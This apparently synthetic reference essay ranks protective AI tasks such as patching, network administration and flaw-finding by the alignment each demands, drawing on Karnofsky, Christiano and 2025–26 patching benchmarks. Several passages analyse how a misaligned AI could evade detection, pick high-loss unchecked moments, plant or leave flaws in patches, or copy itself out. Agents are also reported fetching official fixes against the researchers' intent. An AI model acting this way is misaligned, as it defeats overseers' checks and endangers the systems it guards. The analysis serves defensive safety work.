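# Criteria for ranking protective AI tasks by the alignment they demand

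## What it means for a protective task to demand alignment

A protective task is work meant to prevent or limit harm, such as patching software, watching a computer network for intruders, screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences, or testing an AI system before its release. AI systems can already do some of this work. *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) describes a possible future for computer security in which AI agents install patches and monitor for suspicious activity around the clock, cheaply enough for a small business or a nonprofit. Protective tasks differ in how much harm follows if the AI's goals don't reliably match those of the people overseeing it. The alignment a task demands is how reliably those goals must match before anyone should give the AI the task.

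Suppose a hospital has two jobs for the same AI system. In the first, the system reads the code of the hospital's appointment software, finds a flaw and proposes a patch, a small change that fixes it. An engineer reads the proposal, runs some tests and decides whether to install the patch. In the second, the system has administrator rights over the hospital's network. It can install software on any machine, lock any account and disconnect a ward's computers from the rest, even while the engineer is asleep.

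The AI has the same skills and the same aims, whatever training made them, in both jobs, but most people would want much more assurance about the second. In the first job, an engineer can catch a bad patch before it reaches the hospital, and a patch that gets through affects only one program. In the second, a bad action takes effect immediately and may lock a surgeon out of a patient's records. The difference in the assurance people want therefore comes from the job, and it should be possible to identify which features of a job produce it.

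### Alignment and competence

Alignment here means that an AI intends what its overseers intend. An AI's intentions are the aims that best predict how it will act, including when nobody is looking, and the term implies nothing about inner experience. Competence is the ability to achieve those aims. If a patch breaks a pharmacy's label printer because the AI misjudged how two programs interact, that is a failure of competence. Holden Karnofsky (2022), in *How might we align transformative AI if it’s developed very soon?*, describes a failure of alignment in which an AI writes code that appears to work but quietly corrupts the development environment so that its results look better than they were.

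Mistakes and deception need different remedies. Mistakes occur wherever the work is hard, and a more capable system makes fewer of them. Deceptive code appears where checks are weak, because deception is more likely to succeed there, and a more capable system will be better at finding those places.

Karnofsky divides the disposition we want from an AI system into several properties. Value-alignment roughly means pursuing the objectives that humans would want the system to pursue if they fully understood what it was doing and how it was reasoning. Honesty means giving non-deceptive answers to relatively straightforward questions, corrigibility means allowing humans to alter the system or shut it down, and legibility means helping people understand the system's reasoning. He thought that honesty and corrigibility might be easier to train for than value-alignment, but still far from easy, since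 training may produce a system that only appears honest to its most sophisticated judges. Different tasks plausibly need different mixtures of these properties. An engineer reviewing a patch gets most of what she needs from a legible explanation. A hospital that has given a system administrator rights also needs to be able to take them back, which requires corrigibility.

According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki made a related distinction in a September 2026 essay between goal alignment (adherence to set objectives) and value alignment (the ability to generalise from principles to new situations). He considers value alignment harder, and he wants future AIs to hold human values whether or not they believe that humans are supervising them. A reviewed patch mostly requires goal alignment, but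 the administrator's job requires value alignment as soon as something happens at night that nobody wrote instructions for.

Neither definition guarantees good results if the overseers' aims are bad. *Beyond Defensive Technology* defines defensive technologies as those that preserve the status quo by securing it against change, detecting threats to it, or restoring it after a shock. It adds that the status quo may not deserve preserving. Research on making AI models resist jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) is among the most protective kinds of research, yet a dictator could use it to harden the models that spy on his subjects, and those models would be aligned with their overseer. Ranking tasks by the alignment they demand covers the harm from an AI departing from its overseers' wishes, but doesn't assess whether those wishes are good.

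### Six criteria

Checkability is how easily and reliably someone can tell a good output from a bad one before it takes effect. The proposed patch is fairly easy to check if the hospital has thorough tests for its appointment software, and hard to check if it has none. Reversibility is how fully and quickly someone can undo an action's effects. An engineer can usually remove a patch within minutes, but nobody can restore a deleted record that had no backup.

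Privilege is the access and powers that the system holds while it does the task, and the hospital's two jobs differ most plainly in this respect. Time pressure is how far ahead of human review the system must act. When an intruder moves through a network in seconds, a defender that waits to phone the engineer will act too late.

Dual-use knowledge means results of protective work that would also help an attacker, such as a list of the hospital's unpatched flaws. The last criterion is whether the system fails by commission or omission. In a failure of commission, the system does something harmful, which usually leaves a trace, such as a server crash and complaints about it. In a failure of omission, it doesn't do or report something that it should have. If a network monitor fails to report an intruder, the log looks the same as it would if no one had broken in.

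### Where the question arose

Karnofsky's essay is about a fictional company, Magma, that expects to be able to build transformative AI within a year. It has six months to two years to take special precautions before a rival is likely to deploy something similar. Magma faces what he calls action risk, the risk that its own systems turn out misaligned and do catastrophic harm, and inaction risk, the risk that it holds back and someone less careful goes ahead. He proposes protective work as a way to reduce inaction risk without incurring too much action risk.

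Karnofsky's list of uses for aligned systems begins with "defense/deterrence/hardening". Aligned systems would find and patch security holes that misaligned systems could otherwise exploit. Magma would supply companies and governments with tools to monitor for dangerous actions, and its systems would compete with misaligned ones for money and influence, leaving those systems less to gain. The list also includes alignment research, general strategic advice, and helping governments and companies coordinate, for instance by designing ways to detect each other's risky behaviour without exposing trade secrets. Another use is enforcing regulatory agreements, where Karnofsky mentions military applications and concedes that the category raises many concerns of its own. A single standard of trust seems unlikely to suit tasks as different as patching software and operating weapons.

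For the defensive uses, Karnofsky also requires the safe systems, together with the people and resources around them, to be at least as powerful in aggregate as the less safe systems that others deploy. This makes the problem harder, because a company can't simply give the defence to a weak and harmless model if the attackers are using strong ones. He hopes that deliberately limited systems, such as those that plan only a few steps ahead, could do part of the work.

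Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, approached defence through technology in general. Fortune (2023) reported on his essay "My techno-optimism", a reply to a manifesto by the investor Marc Andreessen. The essay led to the idea of defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which calls for speeding up technology while favouring the kinds that protect over those that destroy, and the kinds that spread power over those that concentrate it. Buterin (2025) added in *d/acc* that such technology should keep people safe without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge".

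That is close to asking for protective tasks that demand little alignment. Buterin illustrates it with a pandemic in 2042 that fades within two months because of air filters, pocket virus testers, and enough people who put on a mask when the tester beeps. In the story, AI recommends well-ventilated restaurants as a personal assistant and checks formal proofs that the privacy tools work. A bad restaurant tip endangers a handful of people, and no AI in the story holds power over a city. The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who said that if very capable AI is perhaps three years away, there will be no time to build all this.

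The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote a 2025 essay, "AI for AI safety", on using AI labour for protective work. By September 2026, the argument for such work had become part of developers' case for going faster. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the need for defensive systems was the strongest argument he saw for continuing to train much smarter models quickly, but warned that it must not become an excuse for recklessness. He wants the defending AI to be both powerful and aligned. How aligned it has to be depends on the task, and the most precise account of a task that can succeed despite misalignment predates both works.

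### Christiano's low-stakes setting

In 2021, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano defined a low-stakes setting as one where people care very little about any small number of the AI's decisions, and only its average behaviour matters, over a period much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. This condition rules out an AI that could quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training process. If an AI in this setting starts to behave badly, its developers can correct it by training it on the new cases before anything irreversible happens.

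The formal version has three quantities. T is the number of decisions the AI makes. ρ (rho) is a bound on how much expected value one decision can lose. It is the largest possible difference in expected value between two outputs at a given step, assuming the AI behaves as an aligned system would at every later step. This assumption keeps the loss from one bad decision from including the losses from any bad decisions that follow. k is the retraining delay, counted in decisions. Developers can train the AI on everything up to decision t before it has to make decision t + k.

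The target is to keep the AI's total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved. The O means "up to some constant factor", and ρk is roughly the damage the AI can do before retraining corrects it. Because of the square root, the allowed shortfall grows more slowly than the number of decisions, so the shortfall allowed per decision shrinks. Suppose one decision can lose at most 1 unit of value, the delay is 10 decisions, and the constant is 1. After 10,000 decisions the allowed shortfall is 1 × 10 × 100 = 1,000 units, or 0.1 per decision. After a million decisions it is 10,000 units, or 0.01 per decision. If one decision could lose 100,000 units, the allowed shortfall after 10,000 decisions would be 100 million units, which is too loose a guarantee to be useful to most hospitals.

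The square root comes from the theory of online learning, in which a system learns from a stream of cases as they arrive. For convex problems, where the loss surface is shaped like a single bowl, standard training provably achieves a bound of this form. The proof doesn't apply to neural networks, which are not convex. Christiano expected them to behave similarly and knew of no experiments that clearly showed otherwise, which is reasonable but well short of a guarantee. The argument also depends on someone scoring the AI's decisions accurately. Christiano chose the setting largely to isolate that difficulty, finding a good training objective, from the risk that an AI might fail disastrously in a situation unlike anything in its training.

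The low-stakes assumption is useful for ranking tasks because it describes the AI's circumstances rather than its character. A hospital can lower ρ by withdrawing the AI's administrator rights, whatever the AI's aims, and can shorten k by reviewing outputs daily. Omissions make this harder, because an intruder that the AI misses and nobody discovers never enters the training data, so the delay before the AI learns from that case has no upper limit.

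Christiano also warned that a process can be unsafe even when the stakes are low at every step. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Such a world can still go badly wrong if people can't understand what the AI is doing. In the hospital example, the AI might request a thousand small exceptions to the firewall rules, each harmless on its own and approved by someone in a hurry. A low ρ is therefore no substitute for checkability, because the people approving each step have to be able to see where the steps are leading.

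### A tolerable rate of bad outputs

A simple formula shows how the criteria act on the demand for alignment. It is this reference's own simplification, and the numbers in it are invented. Let N be the number of outputs that the AI produces, q the share of them that are bad, u the share of bad outputs that nobody catches before they take effect, and L the loss from each uncaught one. The expected loss is then N·q·u·L. If T is the loss that the overseers will tolerate (it is no longer Christiano's count of decisions), the highest acceptable rate of bad outputs is

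q = T / (N·u·L)

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs, checks miss one bad output in five, and the tolerated loss is 10. If each uncaught failure causes a loss of 1, as might be true of proposed patches to minor software, the tolerable error rate is q = 10 / (1,000 × 0.2 × 1) = 0.05, or 5%. If each causes a loss of 1,000, as might be true of an administrator's commands, q falls to 0.005%, or one output in 20,000. A lower tolerable rate demands more alignment and also more competence, because q includes both honest mistakes and deliberate harm.

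Each criterion acts mainly on one of the variables.

| Criterion | Variable | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Checkability | u | Better checks catch more bad outputs and lower u |
| Reversibility | L | Quick and complete undoing leaves less lasting loss |
| Privilege | L | Wider access lets one bad output reach more machines or people |
| Time pressure | u | Acting before anyone can review pushes u towards 1 |
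| Dual-use knowledge | L | A leaked result helps attackers, and nobody can recall it |
| Omission rather than commission | u, N | Misses escape notice, and more outputs go by before anyone reacts |

Some cases fit imperfectly. A system with enough privilege to edit the logs can raise u as well as L. Dual-use knowledge fits worst, because an accurate list of flaws does the damage if it reaches the wrong person. "Bad output" therefore has to include correct output sent to the wrong person.

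Because the formula multiplies u by L, a good enough check can in principle make up for a large loss. With L at 1,000, the tolerable rate, q, returns to 5% if the checks miss only one bad output in 5,000, though few forms of review are likely to be that good. With L at 1, checks that miss one bad output in 100 raise q to 100%, so the task demands no alignment at all. The hospital could take proposals from an AI that produced only bad ones without unacceptable harm, though it would spend a lot of time reading them and get no useful patches.

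### Average loss and worst loss

The formula uses averages, which can mislead when losses are rare and large, even if every failure is an honest mistake. When L is 1,000 and the AI just meets its limit, 1,000 outputs contain on average 0.05 bad ones, of which 0.01 get past the checks. About one hospital in a hundred loses 1,000, which is a hundred times what it said it would tolerate, and the rest lose nothing.

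An AI with hostile aims makes this much worse because it can choose which outputs to make bad, whereas the formula assumes that bad outputs fall at random. Suppose that a bad output would cause a loss of 1 in 990 of the 1,000 cases and a loss of 1,000 in the other 10, so that the average loss is about 11. With u at 0.2 and a tolerated loss of 10, the formula allows a bad-output rate of about 0.45%. An AI that produced one bad output in the 1,000 would have a rate of 0.1%, well within the limit. If it chose one of the ten high-loss cases, the expected loss would be 200, twenty times the tolerated figure. If it also picked a case that the checks would miss, the loss would be 1,000.

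Karnofsky gives a reason to expect this pattern from a misaligned system. If developers penalise bad behaviour and then trust the system once the bad behaviour stops, they may in effect be training it to evade detection patiently and misbehave only when it would succeed. He offers this as a premise of his scenario and says he isn't confident in it. If it holds even in part, a good record in low-stakes, well-checked work is weak evidence about high-stakes, unwatched work. The hospital would learn a lot about the AI's skill with code from a thousand sound patches, but rather little about what it would do with administrator rights. Christiano's bound handles hostile timing better than the averaging formula does, because ρ is the maximum loss from a single decision, however well the AI picks its moment.

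Ranking tasks by worst loss alone, without the average, may not separate them if the AI is capable enough. Karnofsky thinks free internet access could be enough for a misaligned system to exploit security holes, copy itself many times and recruit human helpers. If so, the worst case for almost every task with a network connection is a catastrophe, and nearly all of these tasks would tie for the top rank. The worst losses would still differ between tasks for weaker or well-isolated systems.

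A ranking needs both the average harm from mistakes and the worst-case harm from hostile aims, with the worst case weighted by how likely hostile aims are. Karnofsky considered that risk serious but not inevitable. An engineer who reads each patch and can remove it later limits both kinds of harm, provided she understands the patches. For the administrator's job, a long clean record mostly improves the estimate of the average. The hospital has to take away some of the administrator's rights to reduce the worst case.

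## Writing software patches: how far outputs can be checked

The hospital's engineer can run a patched program before installing it and compare the new code with the old. If any protective task is safe to give to an AI with unverified aims, writing patches for review is a likely candidate. Its safety depends on how many bad patches get past the checks.

### What the usual checks cover

Patching starts with a known flaw and usually a proof-of-concept input, which is a file or piece of code that triggers the flaw, often by crashing the program. An AI agent (a language model that can read files, edit code and run commands) receives the program and the crash report and writes a patch. An automatic checker then passes the patch if the program compiles, the project's existing tests succeed, and the proof-of-concept input no longer causes the crash.

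The developers wrote the old tests before they knew about the flaw, so those tests often skip the behaviour that a patch is most likely to change. *Patch Validation in Automated Vulnerability Repair* (Yu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a flaw in the programming language PHP. PHP's range() function builds a list of values between two endpoints, which can be numbers or letters. PHP gives each type of value an internal number, and the old code added the two endpoints' type numbers to check whether both were strings (pieces of text). A floating-point number (5) and an array (7) add up to 12, the same as two strings (6 each), so PHP read a non-string value as a string and crashed.

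The developers' fix checks each endpoint's type separately and sends mixed inputs to the code that handles numbers. An automatic repair system added a check just before the crash that raises an error if either endpoint isn't a string. Both patches stop the crash and pass PHP's old tests. But PHP is supposed to accept some mixed inputs. The call range(9.9, '0') should count down from 9.9 to 0.9, and the automatic patch makes it raise an error. Only a new test that the developers added with their fix reveals the difference.

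Le, Shi and Xing (2026) use the same example in *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks*. They argue that a patch which silences the crash but breaks part of a feature is "strictly worse than no fix at all", because it gives false assurance and hides the underlying flaw. That seems too strong for the PHP patch, which does block the crash, although it breaks some legitimate programs. Their argument fits better when a patch blocks one route to a flaw and leaves another open, because the engineer will then stop looking.

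### How often passing patches are wrong

Yu and colleagues built the benchmark PVBench to measure the gap. It contains 209 past flaws from 20 C and C++ projects, each with the new tests the developers wrote for their fix. The researchers ran three automatic repair systems, each with two language models (GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4), and gave every combination five attempts at every flaw. Of the 6,270 attempts, 2,952 passed the ordinary checks, but 1,250 of those (42.3%) failed the developers' new tests.

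A little over half of the rejected patches broke a rule about how the program should behave, as in the PHP case. Another 41% changed a different function from the one the developers changed, usually preventing the crash near where it occurred without fixing its cause. The rest were badly coded. One, for example, guarded against a number growing too large with a comparison that the compiler is allowed to delete.

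The new tests are imperfect too. Yu and colleagues compared the 1,702 patches that passed them with the developers' own patches. About 74% were equivalent, and 10% bypassed a safety check. Some of these deleted an assertion, a line that halts the program when something supposedly impossible has happened. Others reserved far more memory than the program needed, so reading past the end of the data no longer caused a crash.

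DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested patching on a larger scale in its AI Cyber Challenge. In the August 2025 final, systems from seven teams worked for about 143 hours without human help on real open-source programs in which the organisers had planted 63 flaws. According to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the systems found 54 of these and patched 43, or 68% of the planted flaws and 80% of those found. One sentence of the announcement instead gives the 68% as a share of the flaws identified. A patch took 45 minutes on average. The teams also supplied 11 patches for real flaws that the organisers had not planted.

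The organisers scored each patch against the crashing inputs that all the teams had found, so blocking a single input was not enough. But the 43 is a combined total for seven systems, several of which broke down. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, a study of the competition's code and records, found no sign of activity from the second- and third-placed systems after about the middle of the final. Another team lost most of its patching score because of a bug in its submission software. When Zhang and colleagues gave the crashing inputs to a general coding agent, Claude Code with the Claude 3.7 Sonnet model, it correctly patched 33 of the 63 flaws without the competition's elaborate systems. The competition therefore measured reliable engineering as much as patch quality.

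In February 2026, the winning team returned to the same 63 flaws with newer agents. Team Atlanta's *Patching Vulnerabilities with Coding Agents in 2026* (2026) describes ten combinations of agent and model, each given up to three tries per flaw and the error messages from any failed try. The team then read all 630 resulting patches by hand. The best combinations correctly fixed about 45 of the 63 flaws, but about 20% of their patches that passed every automatic check were wrong. The weakest correctly fixed about 36, and about 40% of its passing patches were wrong.

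The 145 wrong patches covered 34 of the flaws. Some had more than one fault, and the reviewers sorted the faults as follows.

| Kind of fault | Count |
|---|---|
| Changed or broke normal behaviour | 55 |
| Treated the symptom and left the cause | 38 |
| Added a guard that was too weak or incomplete | 28 |
| Relied on an unsuitable function or type, such as a packet length that an attacker controls | 15 |
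| Chose the wrong kind of protection | 15 |
| Reviewers disagreed | 4 |

When patching a flaw in the logging library Log4j, for instance, many agents restricted a lookup feature to certain protocols instead of switching it off, which was the correct fix. Team Atlanta ran each combination only once, so small differences between combinations mean little. The improvement over time is clearer. Claude Code with a 2025 model had fixed 33 of the same flaws, and about 62% of its passing patches were correct.

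In August 2026 the password-manager company 1Password published much worse results in *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities*. The study covers six recently disclosed flaws, including one in the Linux kernel and one in Google Chrome. Properly fixing each flaw required changes in several places. Claude Opus 4.8 and ChatGPT 5.5 each produced 540 patches per flaw. The researchers varied the prompts, some of which contained wrong information about the cause or the fix, and the working conditions, which ranged from a single attempt to free exploration. After they excluded 400 attempts in which a model had searched for the official fix, 6,080 remained.

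Of those, 26.0% fixed the flaw without causing other trouble. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed unrelated behaviour, and 53.9% left the flaw open, added a new one, or both. TechRadar's *Shock horror — AI-generated security patches fall short* divides the last group into patches that only failed to close the flaw (49.3% of all patches), those that closed it but added another (2.3%), and those that left it open and added another (2.2%). With only correct guidance, the rate of clean fixes rose to 31%, and with incorrect guidance it fell to 15%. The researchers had expected more than 67%.

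The grading behind these figures was mostly automatic. Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet explain in *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* that the two models graded their own and each other's patches, and that people looked at the disagreements. The paper averages the two models' grades because the models differed systematically in how they graded their own work. If both models misread a patch in the same way, there would be no disagreement for people to look at.

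Critics told 1Password that the constraints in its study, which included default tool settings, cost limits and misleading information, may have hurt the agents' performance. 1Password says a developer could plausibly face these conditions, but that it would be useful to study next whether stronger verification would change the outcome. Its October 2026 update does not answer that question. CyberScoop's *More than half of AI-generated patches are broken* notes that the study also left out newer models, such as Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

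*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) has since tested 11 agents on 213 flaws in C and C++ programs. The best, OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol, stopped the supplied crash in 97.2% of cases but produced a patch that survived stronger checks in only 59.2%. In October, Le and colleagues found a similar gap on 112 bugs. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped the crash in 90.2% of cases and passed the developers' new tests in 60.7%. On *CWE-bench* (2026), also from October, Claude Opus 5.5 solved 67% of tasks at the first attempt and 79% within four, but the extra 12 points are useful only to someone who can tell which of the four attempts is right.

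### Why averaging the studies would mislead

These percentages measure different things, so their average would not describe performance on any task an AI has been set. PVBench's 42% and Team Atlanta's 20–40% are shares of the patches that had passed automatic checks. 1Password's 53.9% is a share of all the patches it analysed. DARPA's 68% is the share of flaws that at least one of seven systems patched.

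The studies also chose their flaws for different purposes. The AI Cyber Challenge aimed for broad coverage of real projects, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a single basic technique could handle about half its flaws. 1Password deliberately chose complicated ones. Shen and colleagues kept only flaws whose proper fix lies outside the chain of functions running when the program crashed, so that an agent couldn't succeed just by reading the crash report. A drop from 71% to 59% between two such studies therefore doesn't necessarily mean that newer agents are worse.

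Small differences in set-up also affect the results. Le and colleagues ran Claude Sonnet 4 on the same bugs with and without instructions for building and testing each project. On the C and C++ bugs, the instructions raised the share of patches that stopped the crash from 72% to 92%, but the share that passed the developers' new tests rose only from 28% to 36%. Most of the apparent improvement therefore came from patches that still didn't do what the developers wanted.

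An agent can also look up an existing fix instead of working one out. In one of Le and colleagues' trials, an agent with web access fetched the official fix almost at once. In another, an agent searched the project's history for an earlier repair of the same bug and copied it closely. Shen and colleagues found that, on an older set of public flaws, a quarter of the agents' patches on average closely resembled the developers' own, which suggests that the models had seen the fixes in training. For PatchBench, they therefore moved the flaws into newer versions of each program and altered the surrounding code.

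A check can also reject a good patch. One agent in Le and colleagues' trials wrote a correct fix and a test for it, but the developers' test changed the same file, the two edits conflicted, and the scoring program recorded a failure. *I Tested Whether AI Can Fix Security Vulnerabilities. Well, It's Complicated* (2026) compared five models and found that five of the security tests had rejected valid fixes. Correcting those tests raised each model's score by 3 to 7 points. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability patching has a grading problem* (2026) notes that Le and colleagues reviewed 13 benchmarks and datasets, and that all five built for AI agents left at least one such problem unresolved.

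### What the errors reveal about the checks

These studies show little sign that the agents meant to write bad patches. An agent that has to stop a crash will often put a guard where the crash happens, much as a tired programmer would. The failures are best read as honest mistakes, and they are mainly evidence of how good the checks are. A model with excellent aims and modest skill could produce the same 42% as a model with worse aims.

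To estimate how much alignment the patching task demands, we need u, the share of bad patches that pass the checks. The headline figures instead give the share of passing patches that are bad. PVBench has enough detail to estimate both. If we take the developers' new tests as the standard, 4,568 of the 6,270 attempts failed to produce a good patch, and 1,250 of those passed the ordinary checks, so u is about 27%. The true figure is higher if some attempts produced no patch.

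The same calculation on Le and colleagues' results for a crash-only check suggests that u depends on the model as well as the check.

| Model | Bad patches, out of 112 | Bad patches that stopped the crash | Share missed by the crash check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 63 | 38 | 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58 | 41 | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 44 | 33 | 75% |

The better models wrote fewer bad patches, but a larger share of the bad ones stopped the crash. With samples this small, the rise could be chance. It could also be expected as models improve, because the obvious failures, which don't stop the crash at all, disappear first. Le and colleagues warn that training new models on patches that passed a weak check could also contribute, because it rewards patches that merely look right. Both causes make u worse, even without any bad intent.

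With the invented figures used earlier (1,000 patches, a tolerated loss of 10, and a loss of 1 from each uncaught bad patch), the hospital could accept a bad-patch rate of up to 3.7% if its checks missed 27% of bad patches (u = 27%). Opus 4.7's rate on Le and colleagues' bugs was 39%. For the hospital to accept that rate, its checks could miss only about one bad patch in 40. The comparison is rough because many of Opus 4.7's bad patches would do much less harm than a typical security failure, but it suggests that the usual automatic checks are too weak to be the only check before a patch is installed.

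### Deliberate flaws

None of these studies involved asking an AI to hide a flaw in a patch, so they don't show how much more often deliberate flaws would pass. Deliberate flaws probably would pass more often, because an honest mistake gets past a check by luck, whereas an agent with hostile aims could run the project's tests itself and try again if its flawed patch fails. Against checks that the agent can run in advance, u would be close to 100%.

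An agent could deliberately leave a flaw open by writing an ordinary incomplete patch. Shen and colleagues describe a flaw in mruby, a small version of the Ruby language, where the compiler packed a function's arguments wrongly and another part of the program later crashed on them. An agent's patch guarded one of several routines that read the arguments. This stopped the crash the agent had been given, but a similar call through another routine still read memory that it shouldn't. The agent probably missed the other routines. If it had left them open on purpose, the patch could have looked exactly the same, and an engineer who spotted the gap would not have learned why it was there.

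A new flaw is harder to hide from a human reader, because the patch has to contain code with no good reason to be there. Many patches are short, which makes an unexplained change stand out. A saboteur also can't prepare for tests it hasn't seen. The AI Cyber Challenge's method of scoring patches against other teams' crashing inputs therefore helps against sabotage as well as careless work, provided the agent can't read those inputs beforehand. Le and colleagues found that an early version of their set-up failed this condition. Their agent could open a folder that held both the official fix and the hidden tests, and it reproduced the fix exactly.

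The incidents in which agents looked up official fixes are the closest these studies come to evidence about intentions. 1Password flagged 6% of its attempts for this, although it had barred the agents from the official patches. The agents plainly sought a passing patch in a way the researchers didn't want. But a sensible developer would look for an existing fix, as Le and colleagues say of the agent that searched the project's history. It would be a stretch to infer from this that an agent would plant a flaw.

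If u did rise from 27% to 100%, the tolerable rate of bad patches in the hospital example would fall from 3.7% to 1%. The change is less than fourfold because the ordinary checks already miss more than a quarter of the bad patches. A hostile agent could do more damage by saving its one flawed patch for the program that handles every employee's password. The engineer can limit this damage by taking much more care when reviewing the few patches where a flaw would matter most.

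### Stronger checks

The easiest improvement is to try more inputs. Shen and colleagues used fuzzing, which runs a program on large numbers of automatically varied inputs, to find other ways of triggering each flaw. Their more targeted method found a median of 33 extra crashing inputs per flaw in ten minutes. Testing patches against these inputs cut the success rate of Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol from 97.2% to 81.7%. Further checks compared the patched program's outputs on harmless inputs with those of a correctly patched version and ran the project's tests. These checks reduced the rate to 59.2%.

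The hospital could use the extra crashing inputs straight away, but it couldn't make the comparison, because it would already need the correct patch. The developers' new tests in PVBench have the same limitation, since people wrote them alongside the correct patch. The comparison and these tests are excellent for measuring an AI, but much less help to someone who has a new flaw and no known fix. An engineer can write a new test of what the program ought to do, but she has to work that out herself.

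Team Atlanta also tried collecting passing patches from several agents and having another AI choose the best. It was told only that every candidate had passed the automatic checks. On the flaws where at least one agent had gone wrong, the chosen patches were at least as good as the best single agent's, and usually better. Three candidates worked about as well as ten. When patches are compared side by side, one that repairs the cause tends to look simpler than one that adds many guards around the symptom.

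Choosing among candidate patches can't help when all of them are wrong. For 28% of the flaws in PVBench, the repair systems produced patches that passed the ordinary checks but none that passed the new tests, despite 30 attempts each. On 67 of PatchBench's 213 tasks, all 11 agents failed. The method also shifts some of the trust to the chooser. If the chooser and the agents that wrote the patches are copies of one model, they are likely to share any hostile aim or blind spot. Agents built on different companies' models give better protection, though those models have learned from much of the same public code.

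Human review is still the broadest check, but it is expensive. In 1Password's study, a patch attempt with its automatic validation cost $2.11 or $2.81 on average, depending on the model, not counting the work of confirming that the patch was right. Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to verify the output of two agents on the competition's flaws. Anthropic told 1Password that writing patches had outpaced verifying them, and recommended checks that run the code, with experts still making the final decision. Tim Jarrett of the security company Veracode told CyberScoop that it was premature to let agents merge their code freely, but he expected that human review might often consist of seeing whether an automatic cross-check had approved the code. Approval would then depend mostly on the cross-check. Attackers who quickly exploit new flaws add to the pressure to hurry.

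Formal verification offers a stronger guarantee than testing. Someone writes a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and software tries to prove that the patched program satisfies it. A full proof covers every input within the specification's scope, not just the inputs somebody tried. Yu and colleagues describe several versions. Some treat the requirements for a repair as logical constraints and use a solver to find code that satisfies them. Others rely on contracts, which state what must be true before and after a function runs. Bounded methods check executions only up to a fixed length, so their guarantee is narrower.

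A proof would greatly reduce the need to trust the patch's author, because a valid proof is just as good when a hostile AI produced it. We would still have to trust the specification and the software that checks the proof. Suppose the specification for PHP's range() required only that the function never read a non-string value as a string. The automatic patch would satisfy it, but range(9.9, '0') would still end in an error. To rule that patch out, the specification would also have to state which mixtures of arguments PHP accepts and what it should return for each. More than half of PVBench's rejected patches broke rules of this sort, and Yu and colleagues suspect that many such rules are in documentation and can't easily be inferred from the code. An AI could help write them down, but someone who knows what PHP programmers rely on would then have to check the specification as carefully as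 she would otherwise have checked the patch.

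## Finding software flaws: results that also serve attackers

An engineer approving a patch has to consider everything the patched program should still do. A report of a new flaw is often much easier to check. If it includes an input that should crash the program, she can run the program on that input to see whether it crashes. The difficulty comes afterward, because a confirmed flaw is also useful to attackers until everyone who runs the program has installed a fix.

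In April 2026 the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model that was unusually good at finding software flaws and turning them into working attacks. Anthropic held the model back from general release and offered it to selected organisations for defensive work through a programme called Project Glasswing.

### Confirming a flaw

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic ran its own search for software flaws. The researchers put a program and its source code in a container, an environment cut off from the internet and other systems, and gave the model a short instruction to find a security flaw. The model read the code, guessed where a flaw might be and ran the program to test the guess. It then reported either that it had found nothing or that it had found a flaw,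 with an input to demonstrate it. Many copies of the model worked at once, each on a different file, and another copy then screened out bugs too minor to matter.

Most of the flaws discussed are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory that it shouldn't. A standard tool called AddressSanitizer detects these errors as the program runs, so checking a claim takes almost no judgement. Anthropic sent Firefox's developers 112 flaws found by an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, and all of them proved real. The search is also cheap. A thousand runs on OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, cost less than $20,000 and produced several dozen findings, including a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash a machine remotely.

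Flaws in a program's logic are harder to confirm. A faulty login page may run smoothly while letting the wrong person in, so a reviewer has to know who should have access. Even so, outside security firms had confirmed 94.2% of the findings they had reviewed by 2 November 2026, according to Anthropic's (2026) public dashboard of flaws its models find in open-source software (programs whose code anyone can read, often maintained by volunteers). The confirmed findings include some that other people had already reported and some that maintainers are unlikely to fix. The confirmation rate can be much lower for individual projects. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, reports that the data-transfer tool curl received five findings: three were false, one was an ordinary bug and one was a real vulnerability.

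A crash also doesn't show how serious a flaw is. In April, Anthropic's contractors agreed exactly with the model's severity ratings on 89% of 198 reports. Garrity later compared the model's ratings with those of the maintainers, who know better how people use the program. Among findings that had both ratings, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Overstated ratings push a flaw ahead of more urgent work.

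A run that reports no flaws is even harder to check, because there is no input to try. If the hospital wants to know that its appointment software is safe, not just find a few flaws in it, it has to rely on the model's thoroughness and honesty.

### Flaws found and flaws fixed

When Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws it had found. Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their software in the first month. One partner, the internet-services company Cloudflare, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical severity. Few details of the partners' findings are public.

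Anthropic publishes more about open-source software, which it searched itself. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a post to a public security mailing list, copies the dashboard's first figures. The table combines them with those from the May update and the November dashboard.

| Open-source findings | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
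| Reviewed by people | 1,752 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed | 1,587 | 6,009 |
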